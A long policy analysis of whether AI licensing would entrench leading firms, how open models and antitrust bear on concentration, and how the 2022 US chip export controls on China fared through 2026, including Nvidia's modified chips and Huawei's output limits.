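These figures are only a rough guide to control over AI training. The market shares cover all cloud computing, and Vipra and West were sceptical of Google's claim that 70 per cent of generative AI start-ups used its cloud. A dominant firm at one stage may also encourage competition at another. Nvidia did not want to depend on the big cloud companies, so it gave early access to H100s to CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft then had to rent chips from CoreWeave.

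Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explained why a few companies would probably dominate the frontier even without regulation. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses. They cost a great deal to train but little to run. If training costs F and each conversation costs c, the average cost of q conversations is

F/q + c

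Suppose the fixed cost F is $100 million, roughly the cost of GPT-4, and the added cost of each conversation c is three cents, in line with Altman's remark that a chat cost "single-digit cents". A company with a billion conversations then pays an average of 13 cents for each, while a company with ten billion pays four cents.

Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the best models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. They expected much stronger competition among less advanced models, where developers can use older chips and more engineers have the necessary skills.

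### How much open models changed

Many people hoped that open models would weaken large companies' control of AI. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, doubted that openness alone could do this. They found that companies used the word "open" for anything from a model that outsiders could only query to a full release of code, data and documentation. Meta called Llama 2 open source, although the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, said it was not.

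Even a fully open model did not give people the means to train another one. Developers usually had to rent computing power from a large technology company, both to train a model and to offer it to many users. Companies that released models could also benefit from outside developers' unpaid work and get those developers used to the company's tools. Widder and colleagues noticed that some of the loudest calls to exempt open models from regulation came from the companies those models were supposed to challenge.

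Their findings weaken the claim that licences would destroy an independent alternative at the frontier, because hardly anyone outside the large companies could afford to build one. But people who cannot train a model still gain from having its weights, because they can inspect it, adapt it and keep using it if the company changes its terms. A licence that prohibited publishing the weights would take away these benefits.

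### The case against licences

In mid-2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule. Governments would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and because training keeps getting cheaper, licensing would buy "a few years of time" at most.

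Kapoor and Narayanan's example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which took 384 A100s about 60 days to train. They put the cost at under $1 million. The hourly cloud prices they cite give $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though large customers usually pay less. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run used about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1/90 of GPT-4's total and 1/400 of the executive order's threshold. Falcon therefore shows how cheap models behind the frontier had become, but a licence for only the largest runs would not have covered it. Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that such a narrow licence might be more feasible, but thought it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

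Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licensing to leave the best models with a handful of companies. Thousands of applications built on one model would share its security flaws. A job applicant whom the model rated poorly might be rejected by every employer. A few companies would have great influence over what people could say to chatbots and perhaps over what they came to believe. These harms come from many people relying on the same model, which can happen without licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it was already happening with GPT-3.5. They wanted academics and non-profits to help develop leading models, but did not say who would pay. According to Vipra and West, the largest academic model of recent years had used 1 per cent as much compute as the largest industrial one.

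Howard thought unequal access to the full models was itself the main danger. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a regulator that insisted on safety would have to make developers keep the weights private and offer the public a restricted service. The developers' own staff could still study the weights, retrain the model for any purpose and use it to build a better one. Their advantage would grow with each new model, and even the governments regulating them would know less than the developers did. Ambitious people would then seek positions in the companies or the licensing agencies.

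Howard's objection still applies if only a few companies would need a licence, because he was worried about everyone who would have to depend on them. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already kept the weights of their best models private, so licensing would have changed most for companies such as Meta that wanted to publish theirs. Howard also argued that only the use of a model can cause harm, not its development, but he thought that thieves could easily copy the weights. If he was right about theft, training a dangerous model creates a risk even when the developer never releases it.

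### The charge of regulatory capture

Altman's call for licences made many people suspect that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. Vipra and Korinek described how a company can gain from lobbying for costly rules. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it is a smaller burden for a company with large sales. Some analysts believed that the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, had helped the largest technology companies in this way, and Google's chief executive had recommended the law as a template for regulating AI. Vipra and Korinek cited regulations on computing power as an example of rules that could strengthen barriers to entry.

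The companies' positions in 2023 give mixed support to the charge of regulatory capture. Axios reported in July that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted licences for a small number of very advanced models, with compute as a temporary test until officials had a better way to measure capability. Stability AI, a smaller developer of open models, was wary of a rule that would let a handful of firms continue while shutting out most others. Both positions fit the charge, but Google, which could easily have afforded to comply, preferred to leave AI to existing agencies. Whether a company would profit from a rule is also a poor test of the rule, since the public may need it anyway.

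Paul Barrett of New York University told Axios he worried that companies would welcome regulation in general and then find fault with every specific bill. Altman's testimony in 2025, which was less supportive of regulation, is consistent with that worry.

The history of radio is better evidence of what happens to licences over time. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, drew on it in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024). Broadcast licences originally came with expectations of fairness, competition and a diversity of voices. Broadcasters gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop these expectations, but kept their exclusive rights. Wheeler concluded that licensing had enriched incumbents.

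The comparison with radio is imperfect. The government has to limit the number of radio licences because stations on the same frequency interfere with one another, but it could license every AI developer that met a safety standard. However many AI licences there were, though, companies could gradually weaken their conditions through the same kind of lobbying.

### Antitrust or less regulation

Critics who thought licences would favour incumbents disagreed about what governments should do instead. Vipra and West wanted stronger action against the large companies. They suggested separating cloud businesses from chip design and model development, and requiring providers of computing power to treat all customers equally. They also wanted regulators to block harmful mergers early, as the US Federal Trade Commission had tried to do when Nvidia sought to buy the chip designer Arm. They warned that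 public money could make concentration worse. A proposed national computing service for American researchers, for example, would probably have to rent its capacity from the same cloud companies.

Thierer was more worried about the power of governments. At a Brookings panel in September 2023, he called the proposals for licensing and chip tracking "an all-out war on computation" and said they would recentralise information technology. He favoured self-regulation, which would have done little to address AI Now's complaint about the large companies.

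Vipra and Korinek wanted both competition policy and regulation. They argued that a company with few competitors has less reason to keep its prices fair and its products safe, so governments might have to treat the leading developers like public utilities, possibly through licences with conditions on safety, prices and quality of service. Korinek had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the study of market power and the licensing proposal shared an author.

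The effect of competition on safety was uncertain too. Rivals might rush dangerous models to market, but a monopoly's profits could pay for more powerful models sooner.

Some antitrust remedies would make compute governance harder. A duty to serve all customers equally would conflict with Heim's idea that cloud companies should refuse to run unlicensed models, unless the law made an exception. If antitrust action spread computing power among more companies, officials would have more of them to monitor. AI Now wanted to break up the concentrated supply chain that proponents of compute governance had counted as an advantage.

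### What a threshold would add

Supporters usually replied that a high threshold affects only companies rich enough to comply. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a narrow rule would spare most developers, and that dealing with safety early would let small companies build on the resulting models with more confidence. They accepted that licences could centralise power and that regulators who relied on industry experts might come to favour industry. As safeguards, they proposed powers to stop abuses of market dominance, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, and consultation with academics and civil society.

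One of the lead contributors later said that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's main points, but agreed that it should have said more about centralisation. The safeguards took up only a few sentences and depended on public agencies that the same companies would lobby.

The table gives a rough estimate of when the reply holds. It assumes a made-up figure of $4 million per model for complying with a licence, and that the developer buys enough H100s, at the 2025 price of $26,000 each, to finish the training run in six months.

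| Threshold | H100s needed | Price of the chips | Compliance cost as a share of that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | $416 million | 1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | $42 million | 10% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | $4.2 million | 96% |

Compliance is a minor expense for a developer training a model at 10²⁶ FLOP. But if regulators lower the threshold as training methods improve, to keep covering the same dangerous capability, the same compliance cost could nearly double a small developer's bill. The objection that incumbents would gain is therefore weak against rules for the newest models, but much stronger against rules that follow a dangerous capability as it becomes cheaper to develop.

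Delay could matter more than money. A newcomer that waits six months for approval may release an outdated model. Established companies would face the same wait unless the agency gave quicker decisions to developers it already knew.

Gillian Hadfield, another contributor to the proposal, suggested at the Brookings panel that governments begin with a register of the largest models. Developers would report a model's size, training data, known capabilities and test results before anyone could sell or buy its services. This would burden developers less than a licence, but Hadfield also wanted the agency to be able to withdraw registration from a developer that supplied prohibited users, so registration could come to work much like a licence.

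### Can a rule be both unenforceable and anticompetitive?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed that people who called licensing unenforceable often also said it would stifle competition. He thought the two claims could hardly both be true, though he conceded that a rule might hamper other developers, but not enough.

Licensing could keep out honest competitors and do little to stop dangerous ones if it affects lawful and unlawful developers differently. A company that wants to compete with OpenAI has to advertise, raise money and sign contracts under its own name, so officials can easily find it. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency can work in secret. In reply to Mowshowitz, one reader cited American restrictions on opiates, which reduced legal use but drove many people to illegal sellers.

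Wheeler's experience with radio supports this answer, since a licence can protect a broadcaster's market without ending illegal broadcasting. His agency once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. Such stations keep appearing because the equipment is cheap, but they lack the reach of licensed ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan's two claims can also be true at different times. A licence might restrict competition while a capability takes thousands of chips to train, then become unenforceable once the cost of training it has fallen. By then the licensed companies would have had several years to win customers and collect data.

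Mowshowitz's point is more damaging to Howard's argument. If volunteers could pool their computers and train frontier models, the public would not depend on a few companies for long, but if they could not, limits on compute would be easier to enforce than Howard claimed. Decentralised training lags far behind the frontier, which supports his fear of concentrated power but not his claim that limits are impossible to enforce. Theft partly answers this objection, since governments and criminals might steal the full models while ordinary people had only the restricted service.

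Proponents face a similar difficulty. If every company above the threshold can afford a licence, the rule does not reduce the number of companies with dangerous models. It can improve safety only by making those companies test their models and protect the weights, or by refusing some of them a licence.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies Vipra and Korinek named as market leaders in 2023. The best open-weight models are Chinese. If Amodei's estimates of the gaps are right, no single company is far ahead, and open-weight models probably trail by less than a year. Vipra and Korinek's forecast of a few leaders with strong competition behind them has been largely accurate, but a gap this short is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly.

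American compute rules cannot explain why the same companies stayed ahead. Those companies were already leading before the 2023 executive order, which only required reports. By the estimate Rahman used, even GPT-5's training run was below the order's threshold. Cost is a much better explanation. A run of that size would take about 10,600 H100s for six months, and the chips alone would cost around $275 million at 2025 prices.

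The leading companies' conduct may also have contributed to their advantage. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* accuses the large technology companies of locking in customers and bending the law in their favour. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that outsiders know little about how AI partnerships work because the contracts are confidential. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the leaders' advantage comes from the price of chips and how much from agreements about who gets them.

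A reporting rule that excluded nobody is a poor test of what licences would do. Plan A would be a more direct test, because its small group of companies and its ban on publishing weights come close to the arrangement Howard feared. However, its requirement to publish research would weaken those companies' advantage.

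## The forecasts that the October 2022 chip export controls would backfire

Critics argued that the export controls on China would strengthen the Chinese industry that Washington wanted to hold back, or weaken the American one. Many of them stated this as a testable prediction.

### What the controls restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contains the main rule. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for several kinds of trade with China:

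- Chips that exceeded two limits at once. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, also had to reach 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches that figure. Nvidia's A100 only just met both limits.
- Parts for supercomputers in China. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 10¹⁷ operations per second on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large hall.
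- Equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and components for Chinese companies that want to build such equipment themselves. For processors, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nanometres or below. A smaller number indicates a more advanced process.
- Help from "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. They needed a licence to support those factories even if the equipment they worked on was not American.

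Officials would normally refuse a licence, though they would consider applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. The rule also covered chips that companies outside the United States made with American software or tools, which in practice meant nearly all advanced chips.

In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by saying that China used advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Because China shares technology between civilian companies and its armed forces, officials restricted sales to the whole country rather than only to military buyers.

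The controls also changed US strategy. For decades Washington had let China buy older technology but not the newest, and had raised the limit as technology improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. The United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", he said in a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

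### A faster Chinese chip industry

The most common forecast was that China would learn to make what it could no longer buy. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, set out the reasoning in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* in October 2022. Chinese designers of AI chips had few customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and without more sales they could not catch up. If Nvidia had to leave the market, China's AI companies would suffer at first, but Nvidia's revenue would go to the Chinese designers, who would then have enough sales to improve.

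Allen thought this objection was sound when applied to the restrictions that became public on 1 September, which only stopped Nvidia and its American rival AMD from selling their best chips to China. The October rule also stopped foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, and Chinese factories from buying the tools to make them. Chinese designers would gain little from new customers if nobody could manufacture their chips.

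Peter Wennink, then the chief executive of ASML, expected China to overcome that obstacle too. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he said in an interview on 25 January 2023, reported in Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023). It would take time, "but ultimately they will get there". Wennink knew better than almost anyone how hard the machines are to copy, but he also had an obvious interest, since Washington was pressing the Dutch government to restrict more of ASML's exports. ASML earned about €2.16 billion from selling older machines to China in 2022, or 14 per cent of its revenue, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales*.

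Jensen Huang made a similar prediction about chips. He told the Financial Times in May 2023 that if China could not buy them from the United States, "they'll just build it themselves" (reported in Gordon, 2023, *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise*).

Neither executive gave a date, but CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, from late 2022, quotes two people who did. Tudor Brown, a former director of China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, thought the controls would slow China down for "two to five years, not 10". Wennink himself had guessed in 2021, before these controls existed, that export restrictions would lead China to do everything itself in 15 years. On that estimate the controls would hold until about 2036, which many of their supporters would have called a success. Heim had claimed only that compute governance would buy time. Brown's forecast was much worse for the policy,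 and there was some evidence for it. SMIC was reportedly already making 7-nanometre chips without ASML's most advanced machines, though nobody had verified this.

Chinese state media also predicted failure. In November 2022 the state broadcaster CGTN published *U.S. imposes new restrictions on semiconductor export to China*, an opinion article by Otorbaev, a former prime minister of Kyrgyzstan who was teaching at a university in Beijing. He wrote that China's lag in chipmaking equipment was "only temporary". He named Chinese toolmakers that were making progress but did not say when they would catch up, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

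### Had China already decided?

In the spring of 2023, Allen argued in CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* that the controls could not have set off China's drive for self-reliance because it was already under way. He dated the decisive moment to April 2018, when the United States stopped ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had broken American sanctions on Iran and then the terms of its settlement. The ban brought it close to bankruptcy within months, before President Trump intervened at Xi Jinping's request.

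To support this date, Allen cited Chinese statements, spending and stockpiling in the following years. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper described 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners, seven of them in chipmaking. That November Xi said other countries' protectionism was forcing China to "travel the road of self-reliance". The central government had started a $21 billion chip fund in 2014 and added $35 billion in 2019, as subsidies shifted from profitable products to replacements for foreign technology. Chinese companies stockpiled far more chips and equipment than they needed. A senior American official told CSIS that China's push for self-reliance was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten before the controls.

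That official was defending their own government's policy, but the public record shows that Chinese leaders wanted independence in chips well before October 2022. However, the ZTE ban of 2018 was itself an American export control. If it turned self-reliance from an economic ambition into an urgent matter of national security, it had already produced the effect that critics later predicted for the 2022 controls. Allen answered that the United States had already suffered most of that backlash before Biden took office, so it might as well make sure that China's effort failed.

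His evidence also concerns the government more than companies. Chinese chipmakers had continued to prefer foreign tools because they worked better, regardless of what Beijing wanted. In CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, Matthew Reynolds argued in the autumn of 2022 that the controls would leave them little choice but to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which could use the money to innovate. An American chip executive similarly told Allen that Washington's actions were frightening enough to put Chinese firms off American suppliers without any order from Beijing. The controls could therefore speed up China's industry even if they could not make its leaders any more determined.

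### Lost sales and lost research

American chip companies earned about half of the world's chip revenue, and China was their largest market. Critics expected that losing it would leave the companies less money for research and eventually shrink their technological lead. Reynolds considered the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA especially exposed, because they partly funded work on new machines with profits from older ones, and China was the biggest market for all three. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same*, an analysis published on 25 October 2022, reported that Lam expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023.

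Huang warned of "enormous damage to American companies" if trade in chips with China stopped. He put China at about a third of the US technology industry's market, according to CGTN (2023), and said that without Chinese demand nobody would need the factories Washington was subsidising at home. But on the day the interview appeared, his own company, Nvidia, forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, more than 50 per cent above analysts' expectations. With that many orders elsewhere, Nvidia itself was unlikely to cut its research for lack of Chinese customers.

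William Reinsch and Emily Benson, also of CSIS, made a more careful forecast in East Asia Forum in June 2023. They expected the controls to do little immediate harm to chip designers and much more to equipment makers. They expected the losses to grow because the government did not intend to raise its limits and more products would exceed them each year.

In *U.S. chip export restrictions against China likely to backfire*, a November 2022 article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Li cited an estimate that American chip companies could lose 37 per cent of their revenue. The estimate came from a 2020 study of a complete ban on chip sales to China, but the October rule did not restrict most chips. Li and Otorbaev also both mentioned the $1.5 trillion in market value that American chip companies had lost that year. Much of the fall had causes other than the rule, since the pandemic chip shortage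 had turned into a glut.

### The satellite precedent

Foreign companies could escape the controls by removing American parts and software from their products, a practice known in the industry as "designing out". Some American firms told CSIS in late 2022 that they might lose customers this way within a few years. The China Project also expected the rules to push companies towards designs that did not depend on American technology.

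Reinsch and Benson cited earlier export controls on satellites as a precedent. In the late 1990s the United States tightened its export rules on commercial communications satellites by treating them as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without the restricted American parts, and the American industry's share of the world market fell from 75 to 25 per cent in a few years.

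The satellite case shows that companies can design out American parts, but the risk for chips was probably lower. The satellite rules applied to sales to allies as well as rivals, so buyers almost everywhere had a reason to avoid American parts. The chip controls were aimed at China, so only companies that wanted to sell there had the same reason. European companies also already knew how to build satellites, whereas Reinsch and Benson accepted that no country could soon make advanced chips or the equipment for them without American technology. Reinsch and Benson did not separate the effect of the satellite rules from that of the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, which reduced demand for satellites. Their warning was mainly about the longer term, though they pointed out that the short run in this industry lasts only a few years.

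### Allies, retaliation and older chips

Designing out American technology takes years, but Chinese factories could switch to existing Japanese and Dutch tools at once unless those countries adopted their own controls. American officials admitted in October 2022 that their measures would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The China Project called the prospects of persuading Japan and the Netherlands "dim at present". ASML's CEO, Wennink, was also reluctant. According to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML’s CEO questions US export rules*, he told a Dutch newspaper that "ASML has already sacrificed", because earlier American pressure had stopped it from selling its most advanced machines to China.

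This forecast was the first to fail, since both countries announced controls in March 2023. South Korea was a harder case. A Chinese government researcher told Li that it might disregard Washington, because 60 per cent of its chip sales went to mainland China. Allen expected South Korea to go along with Washington, because the controls had hurt the Chinese competitors of Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big memory makers, and both companies' shares had risen.

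Forecasters also disagreed about retaliation. Reynolds thought China had little to gain from escalating while its economy was weak. The China Project said Beijing might have to respond to such a broad attack on its technology sector, and suggested that it could restrict rare earths, battery minerals, display screens or older chips. By the spring of 2023, Allen could cite Chinese delays to mergers and an investigation of the American memory maker Micron. China had over 80 per cent of the world's capacity for refining rare earths, but Allen doubted that it would gain from withholding them, because its customers would rush to open new mines and refineries. The forecasts that the chip controls would backfire relied on the same reasoning. Allen thought it held for rare earths but not for chips, because other countries already knew how to refine rare earths, while China did not know how to build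 the best chipmaking machines.

The last common forecast was that China would invest in older "legacy" chips, which the controls did not cover, and flood the world market with them. Cars, household appliances and many weapons use these chips. *A Seismic Shift* reported American firms' fear that subsidised Chinese exports could ruin Western producers. *Sino-American Friction and the Threat to the Global Semiconductor Industry*, an essay published on the Japanese site Nippon.com after August 2023, added that losing this large market would leave Western companies with less money to develop advanced chips. It also called the controls the greatest driver of China's technological progress, but this was partly hindsight, because Huawei's new phone had already appeared.

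According to Reynolds, China made 15 per cent of the world's older chips, those at 28 nanometres or above, and one estimate put its share at 40 per cent by 2025. In that estimate, however, the growth came from Chinese investment already under way. The controls might add to the glut of older chips, as Reinsch and Benson suggested, but would not be its main cause.

### The forecast that the controls would work

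Allen made the fullest case for success. He described four "chokepoints" where China depended on the United States, each of which closed a way around the one before:

1. China could not buy the best AI chips.
2. If it designed its own, it would need American design software, and foreign factories would refuse to make the chips.
3. If it made them at home, it would need American manufacturing equipment.
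4. If it tried to build that equipment, it would need American components.

A chip factory needs a complete set of tools, so a good Chinese etching machine, for example, would achieve little until Chinese companies had matched the other tools too. Allen thought they were far from doing so. SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres eight years after Intel. China's leading maker of lithography machines was building prototypes of a kind that ASML had produced in quantity about 15 years earlier. Industry executives doubted that Chinese toolmakers could supply even 5 per cent of the equipment market at 28 nanometres within three years.

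Allen had connections to the policy's supporters. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, paid for his first report. Schmidt had chaired the national commission that recommended many of the measures. But Allen was open about the policy's weaknesses. The rule depended on where a chip was, so a Chinese company could legally use chips in its data centres abroad. Smugglers could easily hide small numbers of chips, and the bureau had little extra money to catch them. He also noted that chips redesigned to stay within the limits were almost as good for training.

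Much of his optimism depended on the limits staying fixed. If China could not obtain chips above the limits while the rest of the world moved on to faster ones, the controls would hurt it more every year. Heim, too, had expected the limits to stay fixed. At the usual pace of improvement in AI hardware, leading chips would be about 4.5 times as fast as the limit allowed by late 2027.

Reinsch and Benson drew the opposite conclusion from the same fixed limits. They expected more products to come under control each year, which would make enforcement harder, cost American companies more and give foreign companies a stronger reason to design American technology out of their products. Both forecasts can hold for a while, with the gap widening as the costs rise. Once China, or someone willing to sell to it, can produce chips above the limits in quantity, the controls no longer hold China back, but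 their costs remain.

### Forecasts as statements that can be checked

Few of the forecasters said when their predictions would come true. For predictions without a date, the table uses a deadline of five years from October 2022, the upper end of Brown's range.

| Forecast | Who made it | What would confirm it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| China recovers quickly | Brown | Chinese factories make processors at 14 nanometres or below in large quantities without new American tools | Late 2024 to late 2027 |
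| China replaces Nvidia | Huang | Chinese companies supply most of the AI chips sold in China | Late 2027 |
| China replaces ASML | Wennink | A Chinese company sells machines equal to ASML's best | About 2036, on his 2021 estimate |
| American research suffers | Reynolds; Reinsch and Benson | American toolmakers cut research spending as Chinese sales fall | Late 2027 |
| Foreign firms design out American technology | Reinsch and Benson | Advanced chips or tools without American technology take a substantial market share | Late 2027 |
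| Allies stay out | The China Project | Japan and the Netherlands adopt no similar controls | End of 2023 |
| China retaliates strongly | The China Project | China restricts exports of minerals or components that American industry needs | Late 2027 |
| China dominates older chips | Reynolds | China makes 40 per cent of chips at 28 nanometres or above | End of 2025 |
| Chinese toolmakers stay weak | Executives whom Allen interviewed | They supply less than 5 per cent of the equipment market at 28 nanometres | Spring 2026 |
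| The gap widens | Allen | The best AI chips that China can get in quantity fall further behind each year | Every year to late 2027 |

A prediction could come true without the controls having backfired. China could reach a 40 per cent share of older chips through investments it made before 2022, and American toolmakers could cut research because of an ordinary slump. It would be stronger evidence of backfiring if Chinese factories replaced American tools with Chinese ones soon after losing access, particularly if they had previously rejected the Chinese tools. Even then, the controls would have failed in their main purpose only if Chinese AI developers ended up with as much computing power as they would have had if they could buy American chips.

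## Outcomes of the chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

By December 2026 the export controls had been in force for four years, long enough to test most of the forecasts at least provisionally. The first test came within weeks of the controls taking effect and concerned a loophole that few of the forecasters had discussed.

### Nvidia's modified chips

In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip in China, the A800, which was an A100 with its bandwidth cut to 400 gigabytes per second, below the October rule's limit. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called it the first reported attempt by an American company to make advanced processors for China within the new rules. Nvidia soon made a similarly reduced version of the newer H100, the H800. It exchanged data at about 300 gigabytes per second, according to Data Center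 Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it.

Heim estimated that slower links would add only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of training, which implied that the controls on chips had very little effect. He told Wiblin that anyone who thought AI important would pay that much, and that the penalty should perhaps be tenfold or more. Nvidia could also keep making its Chinese versions faster as long as their links stayed below 600 gigabytes per second, which undermined the argument that fixed limits would hurt China more each year. In the same interview, Heim was more certain about the restrictions on chipmaking than about those on finished chips.

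American officials came to a similar view of the modified chips. On 17 October 2023 they dropped the bandwidth test, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the changes. They kept the old measure of speed, under the name "total processing performance", and added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

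A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its total performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The A800 had the A100's speed, so it exceeded the first limit. The density test addressed buyers who might use many small chips instead of a few large ones, since cutting a fast chip into four reduces the total performance of each piece but leaves its density the same. In its summary, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the density test as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

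The revised rule also covered 43 more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It treated gaming cards more leniently, which partly addressed Heim's concern about restricting consumer devices. But Chinese companies could still rent controlled chips in other firms' data centres abroad. CSET expected Washington to deal with this in the following year, but Washington took three years to do so.

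After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but faster memory. This made it poor for training but good for inference, where memory speed is often the limit. The rule therefore closed the loophole for training but not for inference, about a year before reasoning models made inference much more important.

### The 7-nanometre phone chip

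On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro. SMIC had made the phone's main processor on a 7-nanometre process, although the October 2022 rule was meant to push Chinese factories back to chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that sanctions had failed.

CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* accepted that the chip was a real breakthrough, but the dates it gives make the phone weak evidence that the controls spurred China's progress. SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and had been working on the improved process since at least early 2020.

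SMIC also relied on foreign equipment. By 2018 its rival TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, the only tools that earlier restrictions had reliably kept out of China. Those restrictions blocked equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips, but hardly any equipment fits that description because factories can use most of the same tools for older chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, American officials approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could make less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs.

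The phone is therefore better evidence for Tudor Brown's forecast of a short delay than for the claim that China would replace foreign tools. Other Chinese companies fared worse. YMTC, a memory chip maker, had spent two years trying to remove American technology from its supply chain, but it still had to abandon an advanced product after the October rule.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

AI chips are larger than phone processors, and a single cluster needs tens of thousands of them. Epoch AI has estimated the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and compared it with Nvidia's.

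| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power made in 2026, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers | 2 × 10¹⁵ per second | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ per second |

Measured in computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's plausible range. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

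The Ascend 950 is even slower than its predecessor in some formats. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, had noticed this in Huawei's published plans and suggested that manufacturing problems might be the reason. Epoch AI's account fits. Many of the main dies (pieces of silicon) in the previous chip, the 910C, reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei reduced its two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably to lose fewer of them to defects. If a process leaves D defects per square centimetre at random, the share of dies with area A that have none is

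yield = e^(−D × A)

With an invented defect rate of 0.2, a quarter of the larger dies would work and almost half of the smaller ones.

Memory limits output even more. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory dies, and Chinese companies have only begun to produce it in quantity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had already called it the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that, of that year's 1.5 million Ascend chips, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 draw on the stockpile and on stacks smuggled in 2025, 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 use other smuggled stacks.

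With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese firms supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

These comparisons use arithmetic speed, which favours Nvidia. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese memory would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. China has plenty of electricity to run less efficient hardware, an advantage examined in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably achieve less of their peak speed. None of these adjustments comes close to closing a 25-fold gap.

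Jensen Huang had predicted that China would build its own chips if it could not buy them. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Chinese designers therefore gained the customers they had lacked, but they could not get enough manufacturing capacity, a limit Gregory Allen had pointed to in 2022. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei dropped its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not satisfy buyers at home.

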